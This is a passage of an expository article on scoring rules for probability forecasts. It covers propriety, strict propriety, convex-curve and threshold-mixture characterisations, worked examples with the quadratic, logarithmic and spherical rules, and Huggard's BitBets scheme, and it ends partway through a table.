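# Smoothness, propriety, strict propriety and prediction-monotonicity: what a scoring rule for forecasts should satisfy

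## How a probability forecast is scored

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a probability forecast a number of points based on what then happened. Scoring rules began in meteorology, as a check on rain forecasts, and have since spread to most fields where people quantify uncertainty. Economists use them to draw out people's beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting website Good Judgment Open scores its members by squared error, while Metaculus, another such site, uses a logarithmic score.

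Some of the most obvious scoring rules are flawed. A rule may reward a forecaster for exaggerating, or give a careful forecaster and a reckless one the same score. These flaws motivate the conditions that a scoring rule should meet.

### Belief, report and outcome

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. That probability is her belief, p. The probability she submits is her report, r, which may differ from p. The outcome, o, is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule for a yes/no question consists of two functions of r. S(r,1) is the number of points she gets if it rains, and S(r,0) is the number she gets if it doesn't.

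Forecasters are asked for a probability because a plain "rain" or "no rain", though easier to mark, can hide differences in skill. *Scoring Rules*, a course text by Zhang and Ding, starts from the simplest scheme, in which a forecaster bets one point at even odds on yes or no. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 60% of the time. One player knows this, and another, Jean, thinks each event is certain to happen. Both bet "yes" every time and end with the same total, so their scores don't show the difference in skill.

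Suppose it rains after a forecast of 70%. The rain doesn't tell us whether 70% was right, because rain would not be very surprising after a forecast of 90% or 40% either. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. MacKay (2025) also points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that nobody ever learns the true probability of such an event. The day's score measures how much probability the forecaster put on what happened, not whether she was right to put it there.

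Scores become a better guide to forecasting skill as outcomes accumulate, but slowly. MacKay imagines events with a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who always reports 60%, and a rival who knows and reports the true chance. Under a squared-error rule, the forecaster does worse than the rival by an average of 0.01 points per question, while luck typically moves her score on any one question by 0.1. She still has about a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and about 2% after 400.

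A long record also lets us compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies, which forecasters call calibration. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, did this for 85 rain forecasts by the U.S. Weather Bureau. Rain became more common as the stated probability rose, but it fell only half the time after forecasts of 80% or more. Brier added that a good match would not have been enough. Someone who forecasts the long-run local frequency of rain every day may match the record well without giving any information specific to tomorrow, so it also matters how often a forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%.

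The forecaster is scored after the event. When she chooses her report, she has only her belief to go on, so she judges each report by its expected score, which is the average of the two possible scores weighted by her probabilities.

Expected score of report r, given belief p = pS(r,1) + (1−p)S(r,0)

This formula does not include the true probability of rain, so we can reason about honesty without settling who is right about the weather.

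### Four rules

Four rules will serve as examples throughout.

| Rule | Score if it rains, S(r,1) | Score if it stays dry, S(r,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | r | 1−r |
| Quadratic | 1−(1−r)² | 1−r² |
| Logarithmic | ln r | ln(1−r) |
| Spherical | r/√(r²+(1−r)²) | (1−r)/√(r²+(1−r)²) |

The linear rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. It is a natural first idea but a bad one, because a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. The same rule sometimes appears as an absolute error, |r−o|, and Kolassa warns in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that this form also rewards reports of 0 and 1.

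The quadratic rule, or Brier rule, subtracts the squared error from 1. Zhang and Ding describe it as the linear rule with an added quadratic punishment, which removes the gain from pushing a report all the way to certainty. The logarithmic rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its scores are never above zero and have no lower limit, so a forecaster who reports a 100% chance of rain before a dry day scores minus infinity. MacKay compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

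The spherical rule scores a report r using the line from the origin through the point (r, 1−r). The coordinates of the point where this line meets the circle of radius 1 are the scores for the two outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares the spherical, quadratic and logarithmic rules, among others, as rewards for language models that make forecasts.

These are the scores for four possible reports:

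| Report | Outcome | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | rain | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
| 50% | dry | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
| 70% | rain | 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.36 | 0.92 |
| 70% | dry | 0.30 | 0.51 | −1.20 | 0.39 |
| 90% | rain | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| 90% | dry | 0.10 | 0.19 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 100% | rain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | dry | 0.00 | 0.00 | −∞ | 0.00 |

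Only the differences between scores in the same column matter, because the rules use different scales. A score of 0.91 under the quadratic rule, for example, is no better than −0.36 under the logarithmic rule. Multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant (an affine transformation) does not change a forecaster's best report.

Using the scores in the quadratic column, the forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 if she reports 70%. If she reports 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75. Reporting 90% would gain her 0.08 on a rainy day and lose her 0.32 on a dry one, and with a 70% chance of rain, the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. Reporting 50% also gives her an expected score of 0.75.

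G(p) denotes the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes an event has probability p. Under the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1−p), which gives 0.79 at a belief of 70%, 0.75 at 50% and 0.91 at 10%. An honest forecaster in a desert therefore expects a higher score than an honest forecaster in a town where it rains on half of all days. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore caution that forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of situations.

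### Where the rules came from

Brier complained in 1950 that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". He wrote that forecasters often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their scores than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and proposed a penalty based on squared errors, ranging from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones.

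Brier's worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The actual forecasts earned a penalty of 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and gave 30% each time would have earned 0.42, and one who gave a climatological figure of 20% each time would have earned 0.44. Brier's mathematical result was fairly narrow. Among forecasters who give the same probability every time, the one who gives the observed frequency gets the lowest penalty. This is close to saying that honest forecasts get the lowest penalty, but it concerns frequencies over a series, while the modern condition concerns a forecaster's belief about a single event.

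The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of rewarding honest forecasts back at least to him. Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy with first stating the condition clearly. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows. The client must pay him so that he states his actual probabilities, and also so that he carries out the experiments the client would have chosen. McCarthy added that Gleason had found an error in the paper affecting the case of two possible weathers, but that he had never understood exactly what was at issue.

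Roby, working in the social sciences, introduced the spherical rule in 1964. The word "proper" seems to date from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. In 1971 Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability, the view that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. He also described how to build proper rules from convex functions (those whose graph curves upwards, like that of G above). Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's description rigorous and extended the theory from lists of outcomes to outcomes of any kind. Their 2007 paper is still the usual reference.

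### Rewards and penalties

A score can be a penalty, where lower is better, or a reward, where higher is better. Brier used a penalty, while Gneiting and Raftery use rewards. Waghmare and Ziegel report that most recent work has returned to penalties, though they concede that a penalty should "maybe be called" a loss function. Both conventions remain in use. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) treats lower scores as better, while *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) treats higher scores as better.

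The quadratic rule suffers most from this, because authors also disagree about whether to count the error once or once for each of the two outcomes. One more version comes from Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, who designed scores for an app that trains people to judge their own confidence. Here is a single forecast, 70% followed by rain, under several versions of what is at bottom the same rule:

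| Version | Formula for a yes/no question | 70%, then rain | Best possible | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2(r−o)² | 0.18 | 0 | 2 |
| Waghmare and Ziegel; Kolassa | (r−o)² | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| MacKay | −(r−o)² | −0.09 | 0 | −1 |
| Gneiting and Raftery | −2(r−o)² | −0.18 | 0 | −2 |
| Greenberg | 1−2(r−o)² | 0.82 | 1 | −1 |
| Quadratic rule as defined above | 1−(r−o)² | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |

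Kolassa advises making sure that everyone is using the same orientation before comparing anything. From here on, higher scores are better, and results from authors who use penalties appear with the sign reversed.

### The four conditions

- A rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's own belief.
- A rule is *strictly proper* if every report other than the forecaster's own belief has a lower expected score.
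- A rule is *smooth* if a small change in the report makes only a small change in the score.
- A rule is *prediction-monotonic* if a forecaster earns more points the more probability she puts on what then happens.

Propriety and strict propriety have standard definitions, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses "weakly proper" for what most authors call proper, and "proper" for what they call strictly proper.

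The other two names each cover a family of conditions, and authors differ in which one they mean. Greenberg asks for "continuity", arguing that users of his app would find it strange to gain a lot of points by moving a report from 0.90 to 0.901. The proofs in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* require a stronger condition, that the score has a slope at every point and the slope has no sudden jumps. An even stricter condition limits how steep the slope can get.

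The terminology for prediction-monotonicity is less consistent. In Greenberg's version, greater confidence should improve a forecaster's score when she is correct and lower it when she is not. Philosophers who study the accuracy of beliefs use the term truth-directedness for nearly the same property, which requires a report that lies between the truth and another report to score better than that other report. Both properties concern the points a forecaster receives once the outcome is known.

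Order-sensitivity, according to *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017), means that a forecast lying between the true value and another forecast should also have an expected score between theirs. Effectiveness, a term from work by Friedman in 1983 and Nau in 1985, goes further by requiring that, under a chosen measure of distance between probability distributions, the report closer to the true distribution always have the higher expected score.

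How these conditions rank depends on what the scoring rule is for. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024), which treats scores as a measure of how good it is to hold a belief, finds truth-directedness "incredibly plausible" as a requirement on such a measure, and certainly more plausible than propriety. It allows that propriety is the natural place to start when the aim is to get forecasters to reveal what they believe.

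## Propriety: honesty as a best report

A scoring rule is proper if honesty is always a best report. In symbols, for every belief p and every report r between 0 and 1,

pS(p,1) + (1−p)S(p,0) ≥ pS(r,1) + (1−p)S(r,0).

The left side is G(p), and the right side is the expected score of reporting r while believing p. Both are calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities, so under a proper rule even someone with absurd beliefs about the weather expects to do best by reporting them.

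A rule is proper only if honesty is a best report for every belief. Under the linear rule, a forecaster who is certain of the outcome does best to report that certainty, and one who believes 50% can't do better than to report 50%. A forecaster with any other belief improves her expected score by exaggerating, so the linear rule is not proper.

### The linear and quadratic rules compared

Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Under the linear rule, the expected score of a report r is

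0.7r + 0.3(1−r) = 0.3 + 0.4r.

This rises all the way to r = 1. Honesty earns her 0.58 on average, and a report of 100% earns her 0.70. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is

0.7[1−(1−r)²] + 0.3(1−r²) = 0.79 − (r−0.7)²,

which is highest when the squared term is zero, at r = 0.7. The table adds the logarithmic rule.

| Report, given a belief of 70% | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
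| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 | −0.63 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, her expected score under the linear rule is (1−p) + (2p−1)r. This rises with r when p is above 50% and falls when p is below 50%, so her best report is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. At exactly 50%, all reports tie. A client who pays by the linear rule therefore learns only which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely.

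If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected score under the quadratic rule is 1 − p(1−p) − (r−p)². She has no control over the first part, 1 − p(1−p), which is G(p). The second part, (r−p)², is her average loss from misreporting, and it is small when r is close to p. A report five percentage points away from her belief loses her 0.0025 points on average.

The linear rule is also improper with more than two outcomes. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a forecaster believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If her score is the probability she gave to the actual weather, she averages 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 by reporting her beliefs honestly and 0.70 by reporting a 100% chance of sun.

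### Proper rules as tangent lines

Checking every candidate rule this way would be tedious. If we hold the report fixed and let the belief vary, we get a geometric description of all the proper rules at once.

For a fixed report r, the expected score pS(r,1) + (1−p)S(r,0) is a straight line in the belief p, running from S(r,0) at p = 0 to S(r,1) at p = 1. A scoring rule therefore appears as a collection of straight lines, one for each report, on a graph of expected score against belief.

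Suppose the rule is proper. At any belief p, the line for report p must be at least as high as all the others, so G is the upper edge of the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards, so G is convex. The line for report r meets G at p = r, where the report is honest, and never rises above it, so it is tangent to G at r.

The slope of the line is S(r,1) − S(r,0), and since the line is a tangent, this equals G′(r), the slope of the curve. Starting from the point of contact at height G(r), one follows the line a distance 1−r to the right to reach the score for rain, and a distance r to the left to reach the score for a dry day:

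S(r,1) = G(r) + (1−r)G′(r)

S(r,0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Conversely, any convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1 gives a proper scoring rule. The two scores for a report r are the heights, at 0 and 1, of the tangent to the curve at r. A forecaster who believes p and reports r then expects a score equal to the tangent's height at p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so she can't expect more than G(p), which she gets by reporting p. If the curve has a corner at r, several lines touch it there without crossing it. The designer can use any of them, and G′(r) then stands for the slope of the chosen line.

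For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1−p) and G′(p) = 2p − 1. At a report of 70%, the curve has height 0.79 and slope 0.4. The tangent there reaches 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.91 at p = 1, which is the score if the event happens, and 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.51 at p = 0, which is the score if it doesn't. For any report r, the same steps give scores of 1−(1−r)² and 1−r².

For the logarithmic rule, G(p) = p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p), and its slope is ln p − ln(1−p). Putting these into the formula for rain gives

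r ln r + (1−r) ln(1−r) + (1−r)[ln r − ln(1−r)] = ln r,

and the formula for a dry day gives ln(1−r) in the same way. This G is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, with its sign reversed.

The linear rule shows that a convex G is not enough to make a rule proper. An honest forecaster's expected score under that rule is p² + (1−p)², which is convex. At 70%, this curve has a slope of 0.8, but the line for a report of 70% runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and so has a slope of 0.4. The line therefore crosses the curve. Replacing it with the tangent at 70% gives scores of 0.82 for rain and 0.02 for a dry day. Doing this at every report keeps the honest-score function the same and produces 1 − 2(r−o)², which is Greenberg's version of the quadratic rule.

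### What misreporting costs, and what information is worth

The vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent at r is the average number of points lost by believing p and reporting r:

cost = G(p) − G(r) − (p−r)G′(r).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the quadratic rule it is (r−p)². For the logarithmic rule it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/r) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−r)], which generally changes when p and r are swapped. Reporting 90% on a belief of 70% loses 0.15 points, while reporting 70% on a belief of 90% loses 0.12. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that, for yes/no questions, the gap is the same in both directions only if it is proportional to (r−p)².

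*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* interprets the gap in two further ways. If p is the true probability and an honest forecaster mistakenly believes r, the gap is how much worse she scores on average because of her mistake. If she first believes r and then learns something that changes her belief to p, the gap is the value of that information to her.

Suppose she starts at 50% and can look at a radar image that is equally likely to move her to 80% or 20%. Looking raises her expected score from 0.75 to 0.84 under the quadratic rule and from −0.69 to −0.50 under the logarithmic rule. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) uses convexity to show that free information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score, because the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at their average. So a proper rule never gives her a reason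 to avoid evidence. Whether it gives her enough reason to pay for evidence depends on how sharply G curves around her starting belief. In his 1956 paper, "Measures of the value of information", McCarthy wanted his weatherman to run the right experiments.

### More than two outcomes

With m possible outcomes, a report is a list of m probabilities that add up to 1, and G becomes a surface over the set of all such lists. For three outcomes the set is a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and the surface hangs over it like a bowl. A flat plane touches the bowl at the report, and the score for outcome i is the height of the plane above corner i. As a formula,

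S(r,i) = G(r) + G′ᵢ(r) − Σⱼ rⱼG′ⱼ(r),

where G′ⱼ is the slope of the surface in the direction of the j-th probability. Leaving aside some technicalities about infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it has this form for some convex G. The many-outcome quadratic rule comes from the sum of the squared probabilities, and the logarithmic rule comes from Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

McCarthy stated the theorem in 1956 without proving it. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, credits Hendrickson and Buehler with proving it in 1971. Savage described his own version as "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous.

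The logarithmic rule allows infinite scores, and its surface becomes infinitely steep at the edge of the triangle, so it has no ordinary tangent plane there. In *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, Waggoner (2021) wrote that experts probably knew how to deal with this but that he knew of no formal proof. He worked out what a vertical tangent plane is and proved that every convex function on the full set of forecasts yields a proper rule, whichever tangents are chosen where there is more than one. If forecasters may submit only some of the possible forecasts, some choices of tangents can produce a rule that is not proper.

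### Threshold rules

The simplest convex curve that isn't a straight line is a V. It generates a scoring rule with a cutoff c between 0 and 1. If the report is above c, the forecaster gets 1−c points when the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the report is at or below c, she gets c points when the event doesn't happen and nothing otherwise.

To see that this threshold rule is proper, compare the two sides of the cutoff for a forecaster with belief p. Any report above c has an expected score of p(1−c), and any report at or below c has an expected score of (1−p)c. The difference is

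p(1−c) − (1−p)c = p − c.

So she wants her report to be on the same side of the cutoff as her belief, and an honest report always is. If her belief equals c, her report doesn't affect her expected score. Her honest expected score is the larger of p(1−c) and (1−p)c, which is the V with its corner at c. A report on the wrong side of the cutoff lowers her expected score by |p−c|, and a dishonest report on the right side doesn't change it. With a cutoff of 60% and a belief of 70%, reports of 61%, 70% and 100% all have an expected score of 0.28, and a report of 50% has 0.18.

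With c = ½, this is right-or-wrong marking, with half a point for each correct call. It can give very different forecasts the same score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses several standard formulas to combine two sources that put the chance of an event at 30% and 80%. Averaging gives 55%, multiplying the odds gives 63%, and a formula meant for independent ways the event could happen gives 86%. A threshold rule at 50% gives all three the same score.

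Crude as they are, threshold rules correspond to real decisions. In an example from Wang and Yu, someone has to cross a university campus that may be covered in snow. Riding is worth 4 whatever the weather. Walking is worth 10 if the paths are clear and 2 if there is snow, so with a snow probability of p it is worth 10 − 8p on average, and riding is better when p is above ¾. Suppose the traveller follows a forecaster's advice and pays her whatever the trip turns out to be worth:

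| Report of snow | If it snows | If it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Above ¾ | 4 | 4 |
| ¾ or below | 2 | 10 |

Subtracting 2 from the snow column and 4 from the clear column, then dividing everything by 8, gives the threshold rule with c = ¾. The subtraction doesn't affect the forecaster's choice of report, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on what she reports. Wang and Yu show that the same construction works for any decision: paying a forecaster the value of the action that is best according to her report makes a proper rule.

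### Building proper rules out of thresholds

A forecast usually serves many people with different cutoffs. One person cancels a picnic at a 30% chance of rain, and another grounds a balloon at 5%. Suppose a forecaster collects points from threshold rules at every cutoff at once, with weight w(c) on the rule with cutoff c. If it rains after a report of r, the rules with cutoffs below r pay out. If it stays dry, those with cutoffs at r or above pay out. Her scores are

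S(r,1) = ∫₀ʳ (1−c)w(c) dc and S(r,0) = ∫ᵣ¹ c·w(c) dc.

The honest report is a best report under every threshold rule in the mixture, so it is also a best report under the mixture. When w(c) = 2 for every cutoff c, the integrals are 1−(1−r)² and 1−r², which again give the quadratic rule.

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved a converse, that under some technical conditions every proper rule for yes/no questions is a weighted mixture of threshold rules, up to a constant for each outcome. The tangent picture makes this plausible. The V of a threshold rule has slope −c to the left of its corner and 1−c to the right, so its slope jumps by 1 at c. The slope of a convex curve never falls, so we can build the curve by adding Vs, each weighted by how much the curve's slope rises at its corner. For a smooth curve, this makes w(c) the second derivative G″(c).

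| Rule | G(p) | Weight on cutoff c |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 − p(1−p) | 2 |
| Logarithmic | p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p) | 1/[c(1−c)] |
| Spherical | √(p²+(1−p)²) | 1/(c²+(1−c)²)^(3/2) |

The logarithmic rule's weight is 4 at a cutoff of 50% and about 101 at a cutoff of 1%, which is why it so heavily penalizes forecasters who wrongly treat something as nearly impossible. The spherical rule's weight is greatest at a cutoff of 50%, where it is about 2.8, and falls to 1 at cutoffs of 0% and 100%.

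The logarithmic rule's weights grow so fast near 0 that the integral for S(r,1) is infinite. We can avoid this by counting the points a forecaster misses instead of those she earns. If it rains, she misses 1−c on every cutoff c at or above her report r, and the weighted total is the integral of 1/c from r to 1, which is −ln r. Reversing the sign gives a score of ln r.

The weights also determine how much a forecaster expects to lose by misreporting. If she believes 70% and reports 90%, she is on the wrong side of only the cutoffs between 70% and 90%. At each of these, she expects to lose the distance from her belief to the cutoff, times the cutoff's weight. Under the quadratic rule, these losses add up to 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between her belief and her report.

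Sources differ slightly on the theorem's history and scope. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the integral formula to 1966 and credits Schervish with a later generalisation. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) treats Schervish's representation and Savage's as essentially equivalent. But Gneiting and Raftery note that Schervish's mixture formula assumes left-continuous scores, as under a threshold rule that counts a report of exactly c as below the cutoff. Savage's tangent formula doesn't need this assumption, so it covers more rules.

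The philosopher Levinstein gives the theorem a practical interpretation. A person may not yet know which decisions her belief will guide, but she can evaluate the belief by averaging the losses from the decisions it might lead her to make. Under some natural assumptions, that average is a proper score.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses the mixture to score programs that answer yes/no questions without revealing their probabilities. For each question, the evaluator draws a cutoff at random, asks only whether the hidden probability reaches it, and records the weighted loss under that single threshold rule. Suppose the hidden forecast is 70% and it rains. The cutoff exceeds 70% on 30% of draws, and the loss on those draws averages 0.3, so the overall average is 0.09, exactly the squared error.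 Drawing the cutoff at random adds noise to the score. For the quadratic rule, the added variance is at most ⅓ per question. For the logarithmic rule, it has no upper limit, and confident mistakes make it very large. The method works on language models whose interfaces let a user nudge the model towards one of the two answers, since the size of the nudge sets the cutoff.

No equally simple set of building blocks exists for three or more outcomes. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) cites proofs from the 1970s that, in this case, any convex function can be approximated arbitrarily closely by convex functions that don't break down into simpler ones.

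### One score determines the other

A designer may know how she wants to score forecasts when the event happens, and wonder what that commits her to when it doesn't. Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, gives the answer in one formula. Take any function S(r,1) that never falls as r rises and is finite strictly between 0 and 1. Then for r below 1, the rule is proper exactly when

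S(r,0) = C − rS(r,1)/(1−r) + ∫ S(u,1)/(1−u)² du,

where the integral runs from ½ to r and C is any constant. At r = 1 the score for a non-event may also drop further, and it must be minus infinity if S(r,1) jumps there.

The formula contains no derivatives and allows the score to jump anywhere, with no separate treatment for jumps on either side of a cutoff. Schervish's formula covers scores that are continuous from the left, and his extension to all proper rules takes a countable sum of integrals. Pruss's proof nevertheless uses much the same building blocks. Pruss splits S(r,1) into steps and pairs each step at a cutoff a with a penalty of a/(1−a) for being above the cutoff when the event doesn't happen. Each pair is a bet at fixed odds in which a forecaster above the cutoff wins 1 if the event happens and loses a/(1−a) if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking when her belief is above a.

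The linear rule fails because it pairs a score of r when it rains with 1−r when it doesn't, which penalizes overconfidence on dry days far too little. If we keep S(r,1) = r, the formula gives S(r,0) = r + ln(1−r), up to a constant. A forecaster with belief p then expects r + (1−p) ln(1−r), which is highest at r = p. If her belief is 70%, she averages 0.34 points by reporting honestly and 0.21 by reporting 90%.

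### Changing a rule without breaking it

Affine transformations don't change a forecaster's best report, so they keep a proper rule proper. The added amount can differ between outcomes. For example, adding five points to the forecaster's score on every rainy day wouldn't change her best report, because her report doesn't affect whether she gets the points. Waghmare and Ziegel call two rules equivalent if they differ only in these ways.

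One useful case is to subtract the score of a baseline forecast, as Forbes does, which removes the desert forecaster's advantage. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the forecaster's score is her quadratic score minus that of a constant 20% forecast. A report of 70% now gets 0.55 if it rains and −0.45 if it stays dry. If she believes the probability of rain is p and reports it honestly, her expected score is (p−0.2)², which is zero when she agrees with the baseline and grows as p moves away from it.

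Sums of proper rules are proper, and so are weighted averages with positive weights, but a difference of two proper rules may or may not be. The logarithmic rule minus the quadratic rule is proper, because the logarithmic weight is at least 4 at every cutoff and the quadratic weight is 2, so the difference has positive weight everywhere. The reverse difference has negative weights and is not proper. A nonlinear transformation of the scores, such as squaring them, can also destroy propriety.

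### What propriety assumes

The definition assumes that the forecaster wants as many points as possible on average. A person who dislikes risk, or who cares only about finishing first, may have a different best report.

The definition also assumes that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. A project manager who thinks her team has a 50% chance of meeting a deadline has an expected score of 0.75 under the quadratic rule if she reports honestly. If she can quietly make sure that the team misses the deadline, she can report 0% and get a full point. The rule then rewards her for sabotage, even though her report is honest. A different problem arises if the report changes the probability, as when a published forecast of a bank run causes one. The definition compares reports at a fixed belief p, but here p depends on the report.

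Propriety is a weak requirement, even where both assumptions hold. A rule that gives everybody three points, whatever they report and whatever happens, is proper. Its G is a horizontal line and every tangent is that same line, so no report beats any other. A forecaster does as well by picking a number at random as by telling the truth.

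## Strict propriety: honesty as the only best report

Strict propriety gives a forecaster the reason to be honest that a constant rule lacks. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every belief p and every report r other than p,

pS(p,1) + (1−p)S(p,0) > pS(r,1) + (1−p)S(r,0).

Strict propriety replaces the ≥ in the definition of propriety with >. A forecaster who wants to maximize her expected score then has exactly one best report, her actual belief, so a client can learn what she believes from her report. The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules are all strictly proper.

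### No straight pieces in G

Under a proper rule, the line for report r touches the curve G at r and never rises above it. A forecaster with belief p loses nothing by reporting r if that line also touches G at p. A line that touches a convex curve at two points without rising above it runs along the curve between them, so a different report can tie with the honest one only where G has a straight piece. A proper rule is therefore strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight piece.

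*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* derives part of this result without the picture. Suppose one forecaster believes 20% and another believes 60%, and G at 40% is at least as high as the average of G at 20% and G at 60%. If both report 40%, their expected scores average G(40%), which is at least the average they would get by being honest. At least one of them can therefore expect to score as well by reporting 40% as by reporting their true belief.

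The mixture of threshold rules gives the same condition in another form. Misreporting lowers a forecaster's expected score only at cutoffs between her belief and her report, so if those cutoffs have no weight, she expects the same score as if she had reported honestly. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, state that a mixture is strictly proper if and only if every open interval of cutoffs has positive weight. One of the rules they use has weight c(1−c)³ at cutoff c, which is zero at 0% and 100% but positive everywhere in between, so the rule is strictly proper.

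The condition in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, positive weight at almost every cutoff, is sufficient for strict propriety but not necessary. A designer could put all the weight on the fractions ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼, ¾ and so on, in shrinking amounts. Any two different probabilities have a fraction between them, so every misreport would still worsen the expected score.

### Rules that leave ties

Zero-one scoring is the threshold rule at 50% with the points doubled, so each correct call earns one point. The average score over many questions is the share of correct calls, and one minus that share is the misclassification rate that people who build classifiers often report. A forecaster who believes 51% expects 0.51 points whether she honestly reports 51% or instead reports 99%.

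A comparison of solar flare forecasts in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* shows that such a rule can miss how far off a forecast was. Forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency were on the wrong side of 50% in 27.3% of cases, and forecasts from Trinity College Dublin in 27.5%, so zero-one scoring puts the Korean agency slightly ahead. But at least once the agency gave zero probability to what then happened, so its average logarithmic score was minus infinity, against −0.587 for Trinity College.

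A rule can also be strict for some beliefs and not for others. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) considers mixtures that use only a limited range of cutoffs, because nobody would act on the others. Suppose the range is 5% to 30%. Any report above 30% then scores the same as 30%, and any report below 5% scores the same as 5%. A forecaster who believes 20% has one best report, while one who believes 70% does equally well with any report from 30% up.

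Ties are easy to remove. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves that mixing any positive share of a strictly proper rule into a proper one makes the mixture strictly proper. For example, a score made of 99% zero-one scoring and 1% quadratic scoring is strictly proper. Under that mixture, the forecaster who believes 51% loses about 0.002 points on average by reporting 99% instead of 51%, which gives her a small incentive to be honest.

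### BitBets and the four-level table

In 2021 Hamish Huggard ran a forecasting tournament at a four-day retreat in New Zealand. Players added up their own scores by hand, so he let them choose from only four confidence levels (50%, 60%, 80% and 99%) and gave them a table of whole-number points based on the logarithmic rule. As he describes in *BitBets*, anyone whose true confidence lay between 73.3% and 93.9% did best to say 80%. A player who was 91% sure would naturally round up to 99%, the nearest level, but would score lower on average than by saying 80%.

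Most of this comes from the logarithmic rule itself. A player who raises her forecast from 80% to 99% gains ln(0.99/0.80) = 0.21 points if she is right and loses ln(0.20/0.01) = 3.00 if she is wrong, so the change improves her expected score only if she is more than 93.4% sure. The same calculation puts the boundary between 60% and 80% at 70.7%. Rounding the points to whole numbers moved the two boundaries to 93.9% and 73.3%.

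Huggard's replacement, BitBets, starts from the boundaries. A player answers yes or no and then looks down a list of bets on her answer. Each bet wins one point if she is right. If she is wrong, the bets lose 1, 2, 4, 8 points and so on, doubling each time. For a player with confidence q, a bet that risks k points has an expected value of

q − k(1−q),

which is positive exactly when q is above k/(k+1). A player who is 89% sure should therefore accept the bet that risks 8 points, which needs a confidence of 88.9%, and all the easier ones. She should refuse the bet that risks 16, which needs 94.1%. If she is right, her four bets win 4 points, and if she is wrong they lose 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.

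| Confidence | Bets accepted | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 66.7% | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 66.7% to 80% | 2 | +2 | −3 |
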